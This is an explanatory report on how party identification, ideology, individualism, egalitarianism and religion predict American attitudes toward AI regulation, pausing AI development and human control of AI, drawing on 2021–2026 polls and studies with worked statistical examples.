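# How political values predict attitudes toward controlling AI and granting it autonomy

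## What counts as confining AI or giving it autonomy, and how are political values measured?

Political scientists, polling firms and campaign groups have begun to study how people's politics relate to their views on artificial intelligence (AI), including whether Democrats and Republicans favor different rules for it and whether people who generally distrust government make an exception for AI. Most of this research is American and only a few years old. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reported a September poll in which 64% of American adults, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, said AI was developing too quickly, while 8% of adults said too slowly. Yet similar shares of both parties in that poll wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control. Whether AI divides people politically therefore depends a good deal on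 the question asked, and polls often combine at least four different things.

### Four attitudes toward AI

Some proposals would limit the development of AI itself. A pause would temporarily stop companies from training more powerful systems. A ban would forbid a whole class of systems, most often superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability across almost all tasks. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely American voters by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, respondents chose between mandatory safety standards and a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. Only 21% chose the ban. Surveys need separate questions about slowing AI development and stopping it, because people may support one but not the other. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, on a poll from September 2026, found that Americans wanted to slow development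 but not stop it.

Government regulation allows AI development to continue under rules on matters such as safety testing or liability for harm. In a typical question, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked American adults in June and July 2026 whether government efforts to regulate AI had been too little, too much or about right, and 68% answered "too little". People can want regulation without trusting the regulator. In a 2023 survey cited in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025), 63% of Americans thought government regulators did not understand new technologies well enough to regulate them. Democrats ask for more regulation than Republicans do, but according to the Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*, by February 2026 they had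 become less confident than Republicans that the government could regulate AI effectively.

Delegation means letting an AI system make or carry out a decision that a person would otherwise make, such as whom to hire or when to fire a weapon. A University of Maryland survey asked about a proposal that nations ban weapons that use AI to fire on targets without human control. Pollsters more often ask about trust. YouGov (2026) asked Americans how much they trusted AI to make ethical decisions. 23% said a great deal or a fair amount, and 64% said not much or not at all. Trust is only a rough guide to views on delegation, since someone who has little trust in AI's ethics may still prefer it to a human recruiter they trust even less.

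The remaining attitude concerns the moral and legal standing of AI systems themselves. Moral consideration means treating a being's interests as mattering for its own sake. Legal personhood means being able to hold legal rights or duties. An entity can have one without the other. Most people think it is wrong to torment a cow, even though a cow is not a legal person. A corporation is a legal person, but few people think it has feelings. A survey question on standing might read: "If an AI system could feel pain, should it have legal rights?"

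A person can consistently favor one restriction on AI and oppose another. A libertarian software entrepreneur might oppose both a pause in AI development and a licensing agency because she thinks the state has no business deciding what people may build. She might also oppose letting an algorithm set bail, because she wants a human official she can hold to account whenever the state locks someone up. A man who suspects that future AI systems could suffer may want to ban anyone from building them and also want legal protection for any that get built anyway. He would belong at both ends of a single scale from "restrict AI" to "free AI".

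Real answers show the same thing on a smaller scale. When the AI Policy Institute asked people to choose between two policies, 63% preferred a ban to no regulation, and 66% preferred mandatory standards to a ban. If all the respondents answered both questions, at least 29% (63 + 66 − 100) must have chosen the ban in the first and rejected it in the second. These people are consistent, since they rank standards first, a ban second and no regulation last. A pollster who asked only one of the questions would have misclassified them as simply supporters or opponents of a ban, depending on the question.

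### Measures of political values

American pollsters usually begin with party identification, the party a person feels attached to. The Pew Research Center's *Identifying partisan ‘leaners’ in cross-national surveys* (2023) describes the standard two-step method. Pew first asks whether people consider themselves "a Republican, Democrat, an independent or something else", then asks everyone who didn't choose either party which one they lean toward. About four in ten Americans first answer independent or something else, but most of them lean toward a party. According to the Pew Research Center's *Party affiliation*, these leaners vote for their party's candidates almost as faithfully as people who identify with the party, and they hold similar views on issues, so Pew counts them as partisans. Only 8% of adults declined to lean in its 2023 reference survey. These adults generally know less about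 politics than partisans do and are far less likely to vote. Some pollsters also measure strength of attachment. YouGov asks Democrats and Republicans whether they are strong or not very strong ones, and a little under two-thirds say strong.

How a survey classifies people in the political middle mostly affects the results for that group. The May edition of the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted 115 independents in its spring survey, 72% of whom said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The August edition reclassified the same respondents, grouping those who had given no party with the independents. This raised the number of independents to 162 and lowered the share who held that view to 61%. The results for Democrats (77%) and Republicans (53%) did not change.

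Ideology is a separate measure, and the simplest way to get it is to ask people to place themselves on a scale. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) uses seven steps from "very liberal" to "very conservative", with an option for respondents who are not sure. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), a study of Americans and Britons, uses a scale from 1 (left) to 7 (right). The weakness of self-placement is that people attach different meanings to the labels. One American who calls himself conservative may be thinking of taxes and another of abortion, and in much of Europe "liberal" suggests free markets.

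Researchers can avoid the labels by asking about economic policy and combining the answers into a scale. *Ideological polarization in static networks* (2025) describes one such item from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters. It asks whether more government regulation, less, or about the same amount as now would be good for society. If researchers use this item to predict views on AI regulation, the correlation is partly circular, because someone who wants more regulation of everything also wants more regulation of AI.

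Other scales measure the values underlying people's opinions on policy. Individualism is the view that people should look after themselves with little interference from government or society. Researchers measure it by asking how strongly people agree, for example, that the government meddles too much in everyday life. It is the usual proxy for libertarian values, but an imperfect one, because a person can resent business regulation and still want the police to enforce strict morals. Egalitarianism is the view that wealth, power and status should be more equal between groups. A typical statement on this scale is that society would be better off if wealth were distributed more evenly. Many studies take both scales from the cultural theory of risk, which holds that people fear the dangers that threaten their preferred way of life. A person can score high on both scales, since plenty of people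 dislike both intrusive government and large inequalities.

Religion also needs more than one measure. Affiliation is the tradition a person names, such as Catholic, evangelical Protestant, Muslim or none. Religiosity is how large a part religion plays in a person's life, which researchers measure by attendance at services, frequency of prayer and the importance people say they give to faith. A Catholic who goes to Mass every morning and one who rarely goes have the same affiliation. If devout people of every tradition were wary of AI and lapsed members were not, comparing Catholics with Protestants could miss the difference.

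All these measures overlap. In the United States, regular churchgoers tend to be Republicans, and so do people who want government to leave them alone. A researcher who leaves party out of the analysis may attribute a difference to religion or individualism when it is due to party.

### Partisan gap, polarization and sorting

A partisan gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of two parties' supporters who give the same answer to a question. In the poll that Labow reported, the gap on whether AI is developing too quickly was 76 minus 54, or 22 points. Polarization means that opposing groups' opinions move further apart over time. A single poll cannot show this, because a 22-point gap could be widening or narrowing.

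A single poll can be misleading, as repeated questions show. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Democrats who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025. Republicans had been the more concerned party, but their share fell by 9 points after 2023. The parties had moved in opposite directions and reached similar levels by 2025, when the Democrats' share was almost the same as the national figure of half. The 2025 poll alone would not have shown this partisan change. On regulation, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked mostly the same people its question twice in 2026. The share answering "too little" rose from 77% to 80% among Democrats and from 53% to 58% among Republicans. The gap narrowed from 24 points to 22, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

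Sorting means that people's party and their position on an issue become more closely aligned, which can happen without opinion overall becoming more extreme. Suppose half the supporters of each party favor a pause on AI. Over ten years, nobody changes their mind about the pause, but many people change party to join those who agree with them, until 75% of one party and 25% of the other are in favor. The gap between the parties has grown from zero to 50 points, though opinion in the country as a whole is the same. Researchers have to interview the same people repeatedly to tell whether they changed their party or their mind.

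The size of a gap is also a poor guide to how well party predicts what any one person thinks. Suppose a pollster questions 100 supporters of one party and 100 of another, and 75 of the former agree with some statement about AI, against 50 of the latter. The gap is 25 points. Now score each "agree" as 1 and each "disagree" as 0. The average over all 200 people is 125/200, or 0.625. The variance, which measures how much the answers differ, is for yes-or-no answers the share who agree times the share who disagree:

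0.625 × 0.375 = 0.234

Party accounts for only the part of this that comes from the difference between the two party averages. Those averages, 0.75 and 0.50, each lie 0.125 from the overall average, so the part due to party is:

0.125² = 0.0156

Dividing this by the total gives the variance explained, or R²:

0.0156 / 0.234 = 0.067, or about 7%

The other 93% is disagreement within the parties. If you had to guess each of the 200 people's answers knowing nothing about them, your best strategy would be to guess "agree" every time, and you would be right 125 times. If you knew everyone's party, you would still be right only 125 times, because guessing "agree" for the first party would be right 75 times and either guess for the second party would be right 50 times.

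Larger gaps count for disproportionately more because the calculation squares them. In its spring 2026 survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat whom Donald Trump defeated in 2024, would have done a better job than Trump of regulating AI. Seventy-three percent of Democrats said she would have, compared with 8% of Republicans. If the parties are of equal size, party explains about 44% of the variance in whether people gave that answer, compared with about 6% for the center's ordinary question about regulation, which had a gap of 24 points that spring. A gap with a small R² can still matter in politics. In the invented example, one party favors the statement three to one and the other splits evenly, which is a difference that a legislator in a safe seat will notice.

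### Limits of the survey evidence

Changing a question's wording can shift answers about as much as party does. The AI Policy Institute twice offered voters a ban on local data centers, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, in identical words. Support was 57% when the alternative was data centers with no AI rules and 38% when the alternative included guardrails. Agree-disagree questions can also inflate agreement, because some people tend to agree with any statement. The institute's three agree-disagree items on human control drew 82% to 86%, while its eight questions on federal oversight, in other formats, drew 59% to 78%, though the content differed as well. Sponsors also choose which questions to ask and which results to promote. *AI Polling Memo* (2026), by Public Citizen, also an advocacy group, highlights a poll in which 57% opposed blocking state AI laws through a military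 spending bill and 19% were in favor. When YouGov asked about blocking such laws without mentioning the military bill, 40% were against, 31% were in favor and 30% were unsure. Samples are often weak too. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) examined 112 studies, of which 43% recruited people online with no quotas or adjustments to make them resemble the population. Only 18% used probability samples, in which everyone has a known chance of selection. Many respondents have also thought little about AI. In the summer of 2026, 24% of the Annenberg Public Policy Center's sample had heard only a little about it or nothing at all. The correlation between people's answers four months apart was 0.64 on AI's effect on the country and 0.55 on local data centers, where 1 would mean a perfect match.

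Even a flawless survey could show only that individualists support AI regulation less than others do, not that individualism is the cause. Age could explain both. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 41% of voters under 35 and 73% of those 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, a much wider gap than the one between Republicans (52%) and Democrats (61%). The influence could also run the other way. For example, someone who loses a job to a machine may come to care more about equality. Or people may take both their values and their view of AI from party cues, meaning information about where a party or its leader stands. Researchers can adjust only for factors they have measured, such as age and education. Experiments avoid this problem when they test the effects of messages and policy proposals, which researchers can assign at random, but researchers cannot assign people new values.

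## Do Republicans and Democrats differ on regulating or slowing AI?

Majorities of both American parties want the government to regulate AI. Democrats usually support regulation more than Republicans do, by as much as 24 percentage points on one question, and are more likely to think AI is developing too fast. The parties differ much less in how worried they are. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 adults, 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Anderson and Bishop, 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*). In a separate Pew survey of 3,605 adults in March 2025, 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats.

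### Support for regulation

In April 2025, Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst asked a nationally representative sample whether the government should strictly regulate AI. They found that 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans agreed. The researchers had expected a partisan divide, because the parties usually disagree about regulating business, but *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* concluded that the two were "of one mind" on AI. That description is generous given the 12-point gap, but they also found that party made no significant difference to people's answers after adjusting for race, education, gender, income, ideology and age.

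Democrats and Republicans overall are still 12 points apart on AI, even if adjusting for ideology removes the gap. Most Democrats are liberal and most Republicans are conservative, so holding ideology constant means comparing, say, moderate Democrats with moderate Republicans. If those groups agree about AI, ideology may explain the difference between the parties.

The gap was twice as large in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, which reports a survey of 1,330 adult citizens from February and March 2026. In it, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. In the full results, only 9% of Democrats and 7% of Republicans said it had done too much. The parties disagreed mainly about whether the government had already done enough, with 38% of Republicans but only 13% of Democrats saying it had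 done "about the right amount". Because this was Donald Trump's government, some Republicans may have been expressing approval of the president more than a view about AI rules.

Answers become more partisan when a question names politicians. The parties differed by 65 points on the center's question about whether Kamala Harris would have done better than Trump on AI regulation, though this was the smallest gap among eight policy areas. The gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points. On AI, 22% of each party said Harris would have done about the same as Trump, compared with 6% or 7% on immigration. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the center, thinks the public is still waiting to see what politicians do about AI, which would leave either party a chance to win people over.

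Neither party has clearly won voters over on AI yet. In a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters in April 2026, 51% said the Democrats would handle AI better and 46% said the Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, which reports a survey of 1,074 likely voters in September 2026, called the Democrats' advantage significant. In that survey, 64% wanted the government to regulate AI, and 26% wanted it to stay out of the way and let the free market decide.

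Democrats may want more regulation partly because they expect more harm from AI, but this explains little of the partisan gap over regulation. In the summer of 2026, 66% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that AI would be bad for employment over the next ten years, and 58% and 37% said it would be bad for the environment. The Washington Times (2026) reported a narrower gap in an Axios-Harris poll, in which 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to harm their career opportunities and wages. In Annenberg's spring survey, 45% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative effect on the country. Among people who expected a very negative effect, 83% said the government had done too little, compared with 43% of those who expected a very positive one. Even if that 40-point difference applied to all of the additional 7% of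 Democrats who expected a negative effect, it would add only about 3 points (0.07 × 40) to the partisan gap over regulation, which was 24 points.

The smallest gaps come from the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group whose June 2026 poll made voters choose between pairs of policies. Among Democrats, 82% chose mandatory safety standards over no regulation, as did 77% of Republicans. Support for a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems was 88% among Democrats and 83% among Republicans. Slightly more Republicans (66%) than Democrats (64%) supported a formal review before companies release a model. The institute called partisan differences on its main safety questions negligible. With about 339 Republicans in the sample, a difference of five points could easily be due to chance.

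The parties differed little more on bans than on standards. When the institute offered a choice between standards and a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, between 64% and 69% of each party chose standards, so at most about a third of either party could have chosen the ban. A conditional ban was far more popular. When asked whether companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it, 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans agreed, though the agree-disagree format tends to inflate agreement. The parties differed more on local data centers, with 63% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans preferring no data center to one with no AI rules.

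The gap is 5 points in the institute's poll and 24 in the Annenberg survey. Sampling may explain some of the difference, since the institute recruited likely voters from online panels that anyone can join, while the Annenberg center drew a probability sample of citizens. I suspect the questions matter more. A Republican who is content with what the Trump administration has done can tell the Annenberg center that the amount of regulation is about right. The same person can't endorse the status quo in the institute's poll, which asks people to choose between mandatory standards and no regulation, and most people in that position evidently prefer standards.

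### The pace of AI and human control

Republicans and Democrats differ more on whether AI is developing too fast than on whether humans should keep control of it. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) covered the September poll that Labow described, by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. About eight in ten adults gave high priority to keeping AI under human control, with little difference between the parties. The parties were 22 points apart (76% against 54%) on whether AI was developing too fast.

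These results are compatible because the questions cover different things. Human control is a goal, and people have little reason to reject it when the question mentions no drawbacks. Whether AI is developing too fast is a judgment about what companies are doing now and whether it should change. A Republican might want a human to be able to switch off any AI system and think companies could build one at full speed. If about 80% of Republicans give human control high priority and 54% think AI is moving too fast, at least 26% of Republicans (80 − 54) must hold the first view without the second, compared with a minimum of only 4% among Democrats.

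Other polls show a smaller partisan gap on whether AI is moving too quickly. In an Economist/YouGov poll from late May and early June 2026, 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents said AI was advancing too quickly (YouGov, 2026). A Fox News poll found that six in ten registered voters thought the use of AI was moving too quickly, with Democrats more likely than Republicans to think so.

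Part of the difference between the 5-point and 22-point gaps may come from the answer options. In a February 2026 survey, 63% of adults said AI was advancing too quickly and 16% chose "not sure" (Pew Research Center, 2026). In the AP-NORC poll, the three answers about speed account for 99% of respondents, so almost no one was counted as unsure. If undecided Republicans tend to choose "about right" when they have to pick an answer, the gap will look wider. Events may also have contributed. By the autumn, Fortune noted, some leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown and Trump was arguing against one because of China.

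The table lists the main questions on concern, pace and regulation, from the smallest gap to the largest.

| Poll | Sample | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and Bishop, June 2025 | 5,023 adults | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | No smarter-than-human AI until companies can control it | 84% | 83% |
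| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory standards over no regulation | 82% | 77% |
| YouGov, May to June 2026 | Adults | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% |
| Eichen and colleagues, April 2025 | Adults | Government should strictly regulate AI | 66% | 54% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Adults | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February to March 2026 | 1,330 adult citizens | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% |

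Even for the widest of these gaps, most disagreement is within the parties. If the two parties are equal in size, party explains about 5% of the variance in people's answers when the split is 76% to 54%, and less than half of 1% when it is 82% to 77%.

### Growth and competition with China

One explanation for the partisan gap over the pace of AI development is that Republicans want safe AI as much as Democrats do but are less willing to give up economic growth, or a lead over China, to get it. Several poll results fit this explanation. In the AP-NORC poll, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that growing the economy and competing with countries like China were highly important, while Democrats were more likely to say this about minimizing environmental harm. The Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reported that, in a June 2026 survey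 of 3,488 adults, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI.

In a Politico poll from September 2026, 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split over whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries to reduce that risk (Goddard, 2026). Many people, particularly Trump's voters, prioritized keeping the lead. These results don't establish the causal claim in Goddard's headline, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, because a group can care more about China and also be warier of regulation without one causing the other.

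Both parties' support for restrictions on AI seems to depend on what the restriction is for. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to support export controls to keep AI software and hardware from adversaries (72% to 61%), testing of the most capable models for national security risks (65% to 56%), and cybersecurity requirements for developers (71% to 65%). People who simply disliked rules on AI companies would have opposed these measures too. Democrats were more likely to support international coordination (55% to 49%) and safety standards led by the government (67% to 61%).

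Still, the trade-off cannot be the whole explanation. The widest gaps in the table came from the AP-NORC question about pace and the Annenberg question about regulation, which mention neither China nor growth. Some respondents may have had China in mind anyway, but the parties were close together on the institute's questions, which presented most policies alongside the strongest objection to them.

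Comparing age groups also suggests that people can want both to beat China and to have rules for AI. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 56% of people aged 65 and over thought American leadership in AI was extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30, a 30-point gap that is wider than the one between the parties. Yet similar shares of the oldest and youngest groups were more concerned than excited about AI (59% and 55%). In the Annenberg survey that summer, 70% of the oldest group and 74% of the youngest said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The comparison is rough, since old and young people differ in many other ways.

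Republicans also don't seem more afraid than Democrats that China is winning. In Pew's survey, 43% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans thought China was ahead in developing AI. When the Annenberg center asked in the spring how AI would affect American competition with China, only 4% of Republicans expected a positive effect, while 40% expected a negative one and 29% were unsure. Respondents could have taken "negative" to mean either that America would lose ground or that the rivalry would become more dangerous.

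To settle the matter, a pollster could ask a random half of a sample whether companies should slow AI development, and the other half whether companies should slow it even if China took the lead. If the partisan gap were wider in the second group, the trade-off would be the reason. Without that comparison, the evidence shows that Republicans care more about leading, which probably accounts for some of their reluctance to slow down.

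### Changes in the partisan gap

Since 2021, Pew has asked in the same form whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. It varies the order of the first two answers so that neither benefits from coming first (Pew Research Center, 2026). The parties were level by 2025, but the gap began to close only after 2023. In 2021, 37% of people nationally were more concerned than excited, which implies a Republican figure in the low to middle 40s. By 2023, the Republican figure was 59%. Concern rose steeply in both parties over those two years, as the release of ChatGPT pushed AI into the news (Tech Brew, 2025), but the gap of roughly 13 points hardly changed.

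*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 52% of U.S. adults were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, but it breaks that figure down only by age, not by party. An AI Policy Institute poll that month found that 61% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans were more concerned than excited. That 9-point gap does not show that the earlier 1-point gap on Pew's question has widened, because the institute polled likely voters rather than all adults and asked them to weigh excitement about "the growth of AI" against concern about its risks.

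Democrats have replaced Republicans as the party with less confidence in the government to regulate AI. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) compared Pew surveys from 2024 and February 2026, the latter of 5,119 adults. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By 2026, the figures were 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats. Joe Biden was president in 2024 and Donald Trump in 2026, so the most likely reason is that people trust the government more when their own party runs it. A result from March 2025 supports this. Anderson and Bishop reported that 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI, far more than trusted the United States to do so, while only a third of Republicans trusted the EU.

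National figures can hide opposite shifts within the two parties. The Fox News poll found that 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, a share that had changed little since 2023. In Pew's surveys, the national share with little or no confidence rose by 5 points, but it rose by 20 points among Democrats and fell by 9 among Republicans.

Democrats and Republicans have moved apart in their trust in AI companies. In 2024, almost equal shares of Democrats (59%) and Republicans (60%) had little or no confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly. By 2026, the share had risen to 65% among Democrats and fallen to 53% among Republicans, which is polarization in the strict sense. The change of president does not directly explain this, since it did not change who controls the companies. But Democrats may have come to associate the companies with the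 administration, or Republicans may have warmed to an industry that the president supports.

The partisan gap over regulating AI barely changed between the Annenberg Public Policy Center's two surveys in 2026. Opposition to new data centers nearby rose sharply in both parties, from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans, without widening the gap between them.

The polls above cannot show a trend by party in views on the pace of AI development, because they did not repeat the same questions. The 5-point gap in YouGov's early June poll and the 22-point gap in AP-NORC's September poll come from different questions, so the difference between them may not reflect a sudden widening. Even YouGov's national figure fell from 71% to 65% in three weeks of May, on questions it described as similar. The party figures in the Pew and Annenberg series stop before the autumn of 2026,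 so they cannot show whether the midterm election campaign, in which data centers became a prominent issue, drove the parties apart.

### Beliefs about who gains and who loses

Borwein, Magistro and colleagues, in *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, dispute the idea that AI has so far escaped party politics. They argue that politicians' ability to exploit AI depends on who the public expects to win and lose from it, and that these expectations already follow party lines. Their study, a preprint later published in *Public Opinion Quarterly*, used a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians. YouGov conducted the survey in November 2023 (Magistro 2026, *Mapping the Mindsets*). Respondents predicted whether AI would help workers or replace them, whether it would raise or lower wages and hiring, and how it would affect prices and product quality.

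The researchers used latent class analysis to look for groups of people who answered the whole set of questions in similar ways. The method assumes that everyone belongs to one of a few hidden groups, each with its own probability of giving each answer. A computer then searches for the group sizes and probabilities that best fit the pattern of answers.

Suppose a survey asks three yes-or-no questions: whether AI will replace workers, cut wages and harm consumers. Half the population are pessimists, who say yes to each question with a probability of 90%, and the other half are optimists, who say yes with a probability of 20%. On every question, 55% of people will say yes. If the answers were unrelated, about 17% of people would say yes to all three (0.55³). In fact about 37% will, nearly all of them pessimists:

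0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.2³ = 0.3645 + 0.004 = 0.3685

The computer detects two groups from that surplus of people who answer yes to everything. It then calculates which group each person probably belongs to. Someone who says yes to all three questions has a 99% probability of being a pessimist (0.3645 / 0.3685). Someone who says yes to the first two and no to the third is harder to place, with a 72% probability of being a pessimist. Researchers still decide how many groups to look for and what to call them, so the groups are partly a matter of judgment.

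Borwein and colleagues found four groups. Complementers expect AI to make workers more capable, Substituters expect it to replace them, and Uncertains do not know what to expect. Magistro describes the fourth group, the Skeptics, as highly doubtful about the effects that people predict for AI, while *Tracking Americans' Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace*, the Russell Sage Foundation's summary of her next project, describes them as lacking decisive views.

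Substituters were more likely to support taxes on automation, limits on immigration and heavy regulation of AI, all of which might delay job losses. Complementers preferred to help workers adapt through retraining or wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost income when someone has to take a lower-paid job. The groups also voted differently, and Borwein and colleagues concluded that beliefs about AI were "polarizing voters along existing partisan lines".

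That conclusion doesn't necessarily conflict with the polls. The poll questions are about whether the government should regulate AI, and majorities of both parties can say yes while disagreeing about whom AI will hurt and what to do for them. Borwein and colleagues may therefore be right that politicians have disagreements to draw on, even though Republicans and Democrats have similar views on an off switch.

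A single survey cannot show that the parties are moving apart, so it does not support the word "polarizing." Dolan (2026) wrote in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* that voters were already sorting themselves into opposing camps, and the same objection applies. The policies that Substituters favor are also split between the parties, since limiting immigration is mainly a Republican cause and Democrats are keener on regulating AI.

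A related experiment gives some idea of where the parties stood in 2023. In *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, Magistro, Borwein and colleagues used answers from the same survey to compare generative AI with offshoring, which means moving work to other countries. They ran a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies several features of a proposal, here including changes in jobs and prices, so that differences in support can be attributed to those features. A respondent might compare AI that cuts prices but eliminates some jobs with offshoring that has the same effects.

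People cared about prices at least as much as jobs in every scenario. They also preferred AI to offshoring, especially Democrats, while Republicans' support was more varied. Magistro and colleagues interpreted this as an emerging partisan divide in the United States. The preference for AI over offshoring partly reflects views about offshoring, so it does not prove that Democrats liked AI itself.

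But it does fit what Pew found that year, when Republicans were the more worried party by 13 points. By 2026 Democrats were more likely to expect AI to destroy jobs, to say it was moving too fast and to distrust the companies building it. If beliefs about AI did split along party lines in November 2023, that split may since have reversed, so it would be a poor guide to where the parties will end up. Politicians may also reason differently from their voters. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* reports parallel surveys of 1,100 local politicians in Canada and 5,510 of their constituents, which found that the two groups differed systematically in how they expected AI to affect firms, consumers and workers.

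Magistro's next project should help show whether the parties' views are changing. It will run a four-minute survey on these beliefs four times over 18 months, with 2,000 Americans each time, and compare how the beliefs change among supporters of each party.

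## Do individualist, egalitarian and left-right views predict support for AI regulation?

Political values predict support for AI regulation in some surveys and hardly at all in others. In an American survey from 2021, researchers could explain more than twice as much of the variation in views on government regulation when they added four values, including individualism and egalitarianism, to their analysis. In a survey of seven countries in December 2025, people on the economic left and right gave almost the same answers when asked whether AI requires regulation. European surveys fall between these two, and people on the left support public intervention slightly more than people on the right.

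### The cultural theory of risk

The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky set out the cultural theory of risk in *Risk and Culture* (1982). Any society faces more dangers than it can attend to, and they argued that people's way of life determines which ones they notice. People who prize free enterprise will tend to play down pollution because taking it seriously would mean restricting businesses, which is the same reason people who resent the power of large companies will tend to take it seriously.

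Douglas and Wildavsky classified ways of life along two dimensions. "Group" is how much a person's life revolves around a collective, and "grid" is how much rank and fixed roles decide what a person may do. Individualists are low on both. Egalitarians belong to a close group but reject ranks within it, while hierarchists accept the group and its ranks. Fatalists have no group to support them and live under rules that other people make.

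Survey researchers who wrote a separate scale for each of the four types found that many people scored high on several at once. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues instead measured the two dimensions directly. One scale runs from communitarianism to individualism and includes, for example, the statement that it is not the government's business to protect people from themselves. The other runs from hierarchy to egalitarianism. Egalitarians tend to agree that discrimination against minorities is still a very serious problem, while hierarchists tend to agree that the country has gone too far in pushing equal rights. Critics object that two scales leave no room for fatalists and do not treat hierarchy as a value in its own right.

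For AI, the theory predicts that individualists will resist regulation, since it lets the state decide what people may build and buy. It also predicts that egalitarians will distrust the technology, since a few rich companies control it and it could put low-paid workers out of a job.

### Cultural values in the United States in 2021

O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues tested these ideas in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (2022). They ran two surveys in April and May 2021, about eighteen months before the release of ChatGPT. One covered 3,524 American adults from an online panel, with quotas for age, gender, race and region. The other covered 425 students finishing a graduate AI course in Georgia Tech's online master's programs, nearly all of whom had worked in computing or another technical field.

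Respondents answered four questions each on individualism, egalitarianism, risk aversion and techno-skepticism. The questions on individualism and egalitarianism were adapted from Kahan's scales, and those on techno-skepticism included the statement "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable". Respondents then said, on five-point scales, whether AI would benefit them, whether it would benefit society, and whether they supported its use, its careful management and its regulation by the government. The survey separated management from regulation because a person can want AI kept under control without wanting the government to do it.

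O'Shaughnessy and colleagues analyzed the adults' answers with a structural equation model, which estimates several linked equations at once. One part of the model infers values that can't be observed directly. For individualism, it uses what the answers to the four individualism questions have in common and treats the rest of each answer as noise. Another part connects the inferred values to opinions about AI, along paths that the researchers chose in advance. The model allowed the four values, and characteristics such as age, income and political orientation, to influence how much benefit people expected from AI. All of these and expected benefit could influence support for using, managing or regulating AI. A computer then searches for the path strengths that best reproduce the correlations in the data.

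A value can therefore affect an opinion both directly and through expected benefit. Suppose that one extra point of individualism directly raises support for using AI by 0.1. Suppose it also raises expected benefit by 0.2, and that each point of expected benefit raises support for use by 0.5. The total effect is then:

0.1 + (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.2

In their model, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues assumed that values shape views of AI and not the reverse. This was reasonable in 2021, when few people had thought much about AI, but the data cannot confirm it because a different arrangement of paths could produce the same correlations.

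To find out how much the values mattered, the researchers refitted the model with all 20 paths from the four values to the five opinions set to zero. This version fitted the data clearly worse. The table shows how much of the variance in each opinion each version explained.

| Opinion | With the four values | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| AI will benefit me | 27.4% | 13.4% |
| AI will benefit society | 26.2% | 11.0% |
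| Support for using AI | 47.0% | 46.1% |
| Support for careful management | 23.5% | 9.0% |
| Support for government regulation | 20.1% | 8.4% |

Both versions included age, education, income and political orientation, so the values predicted a good deal that those characteristics could not. But political values may account for only part of the fall of about 12 points on regulation. Techno-skepticism and risk aversion are not political values, and someone who is uneasy about new technology might want AI regulated whatever she thinks of the state or of inequality. The researchers removed all four values together, so the 12 points are best read as an upper limit on what individualism and egalitarianism added.

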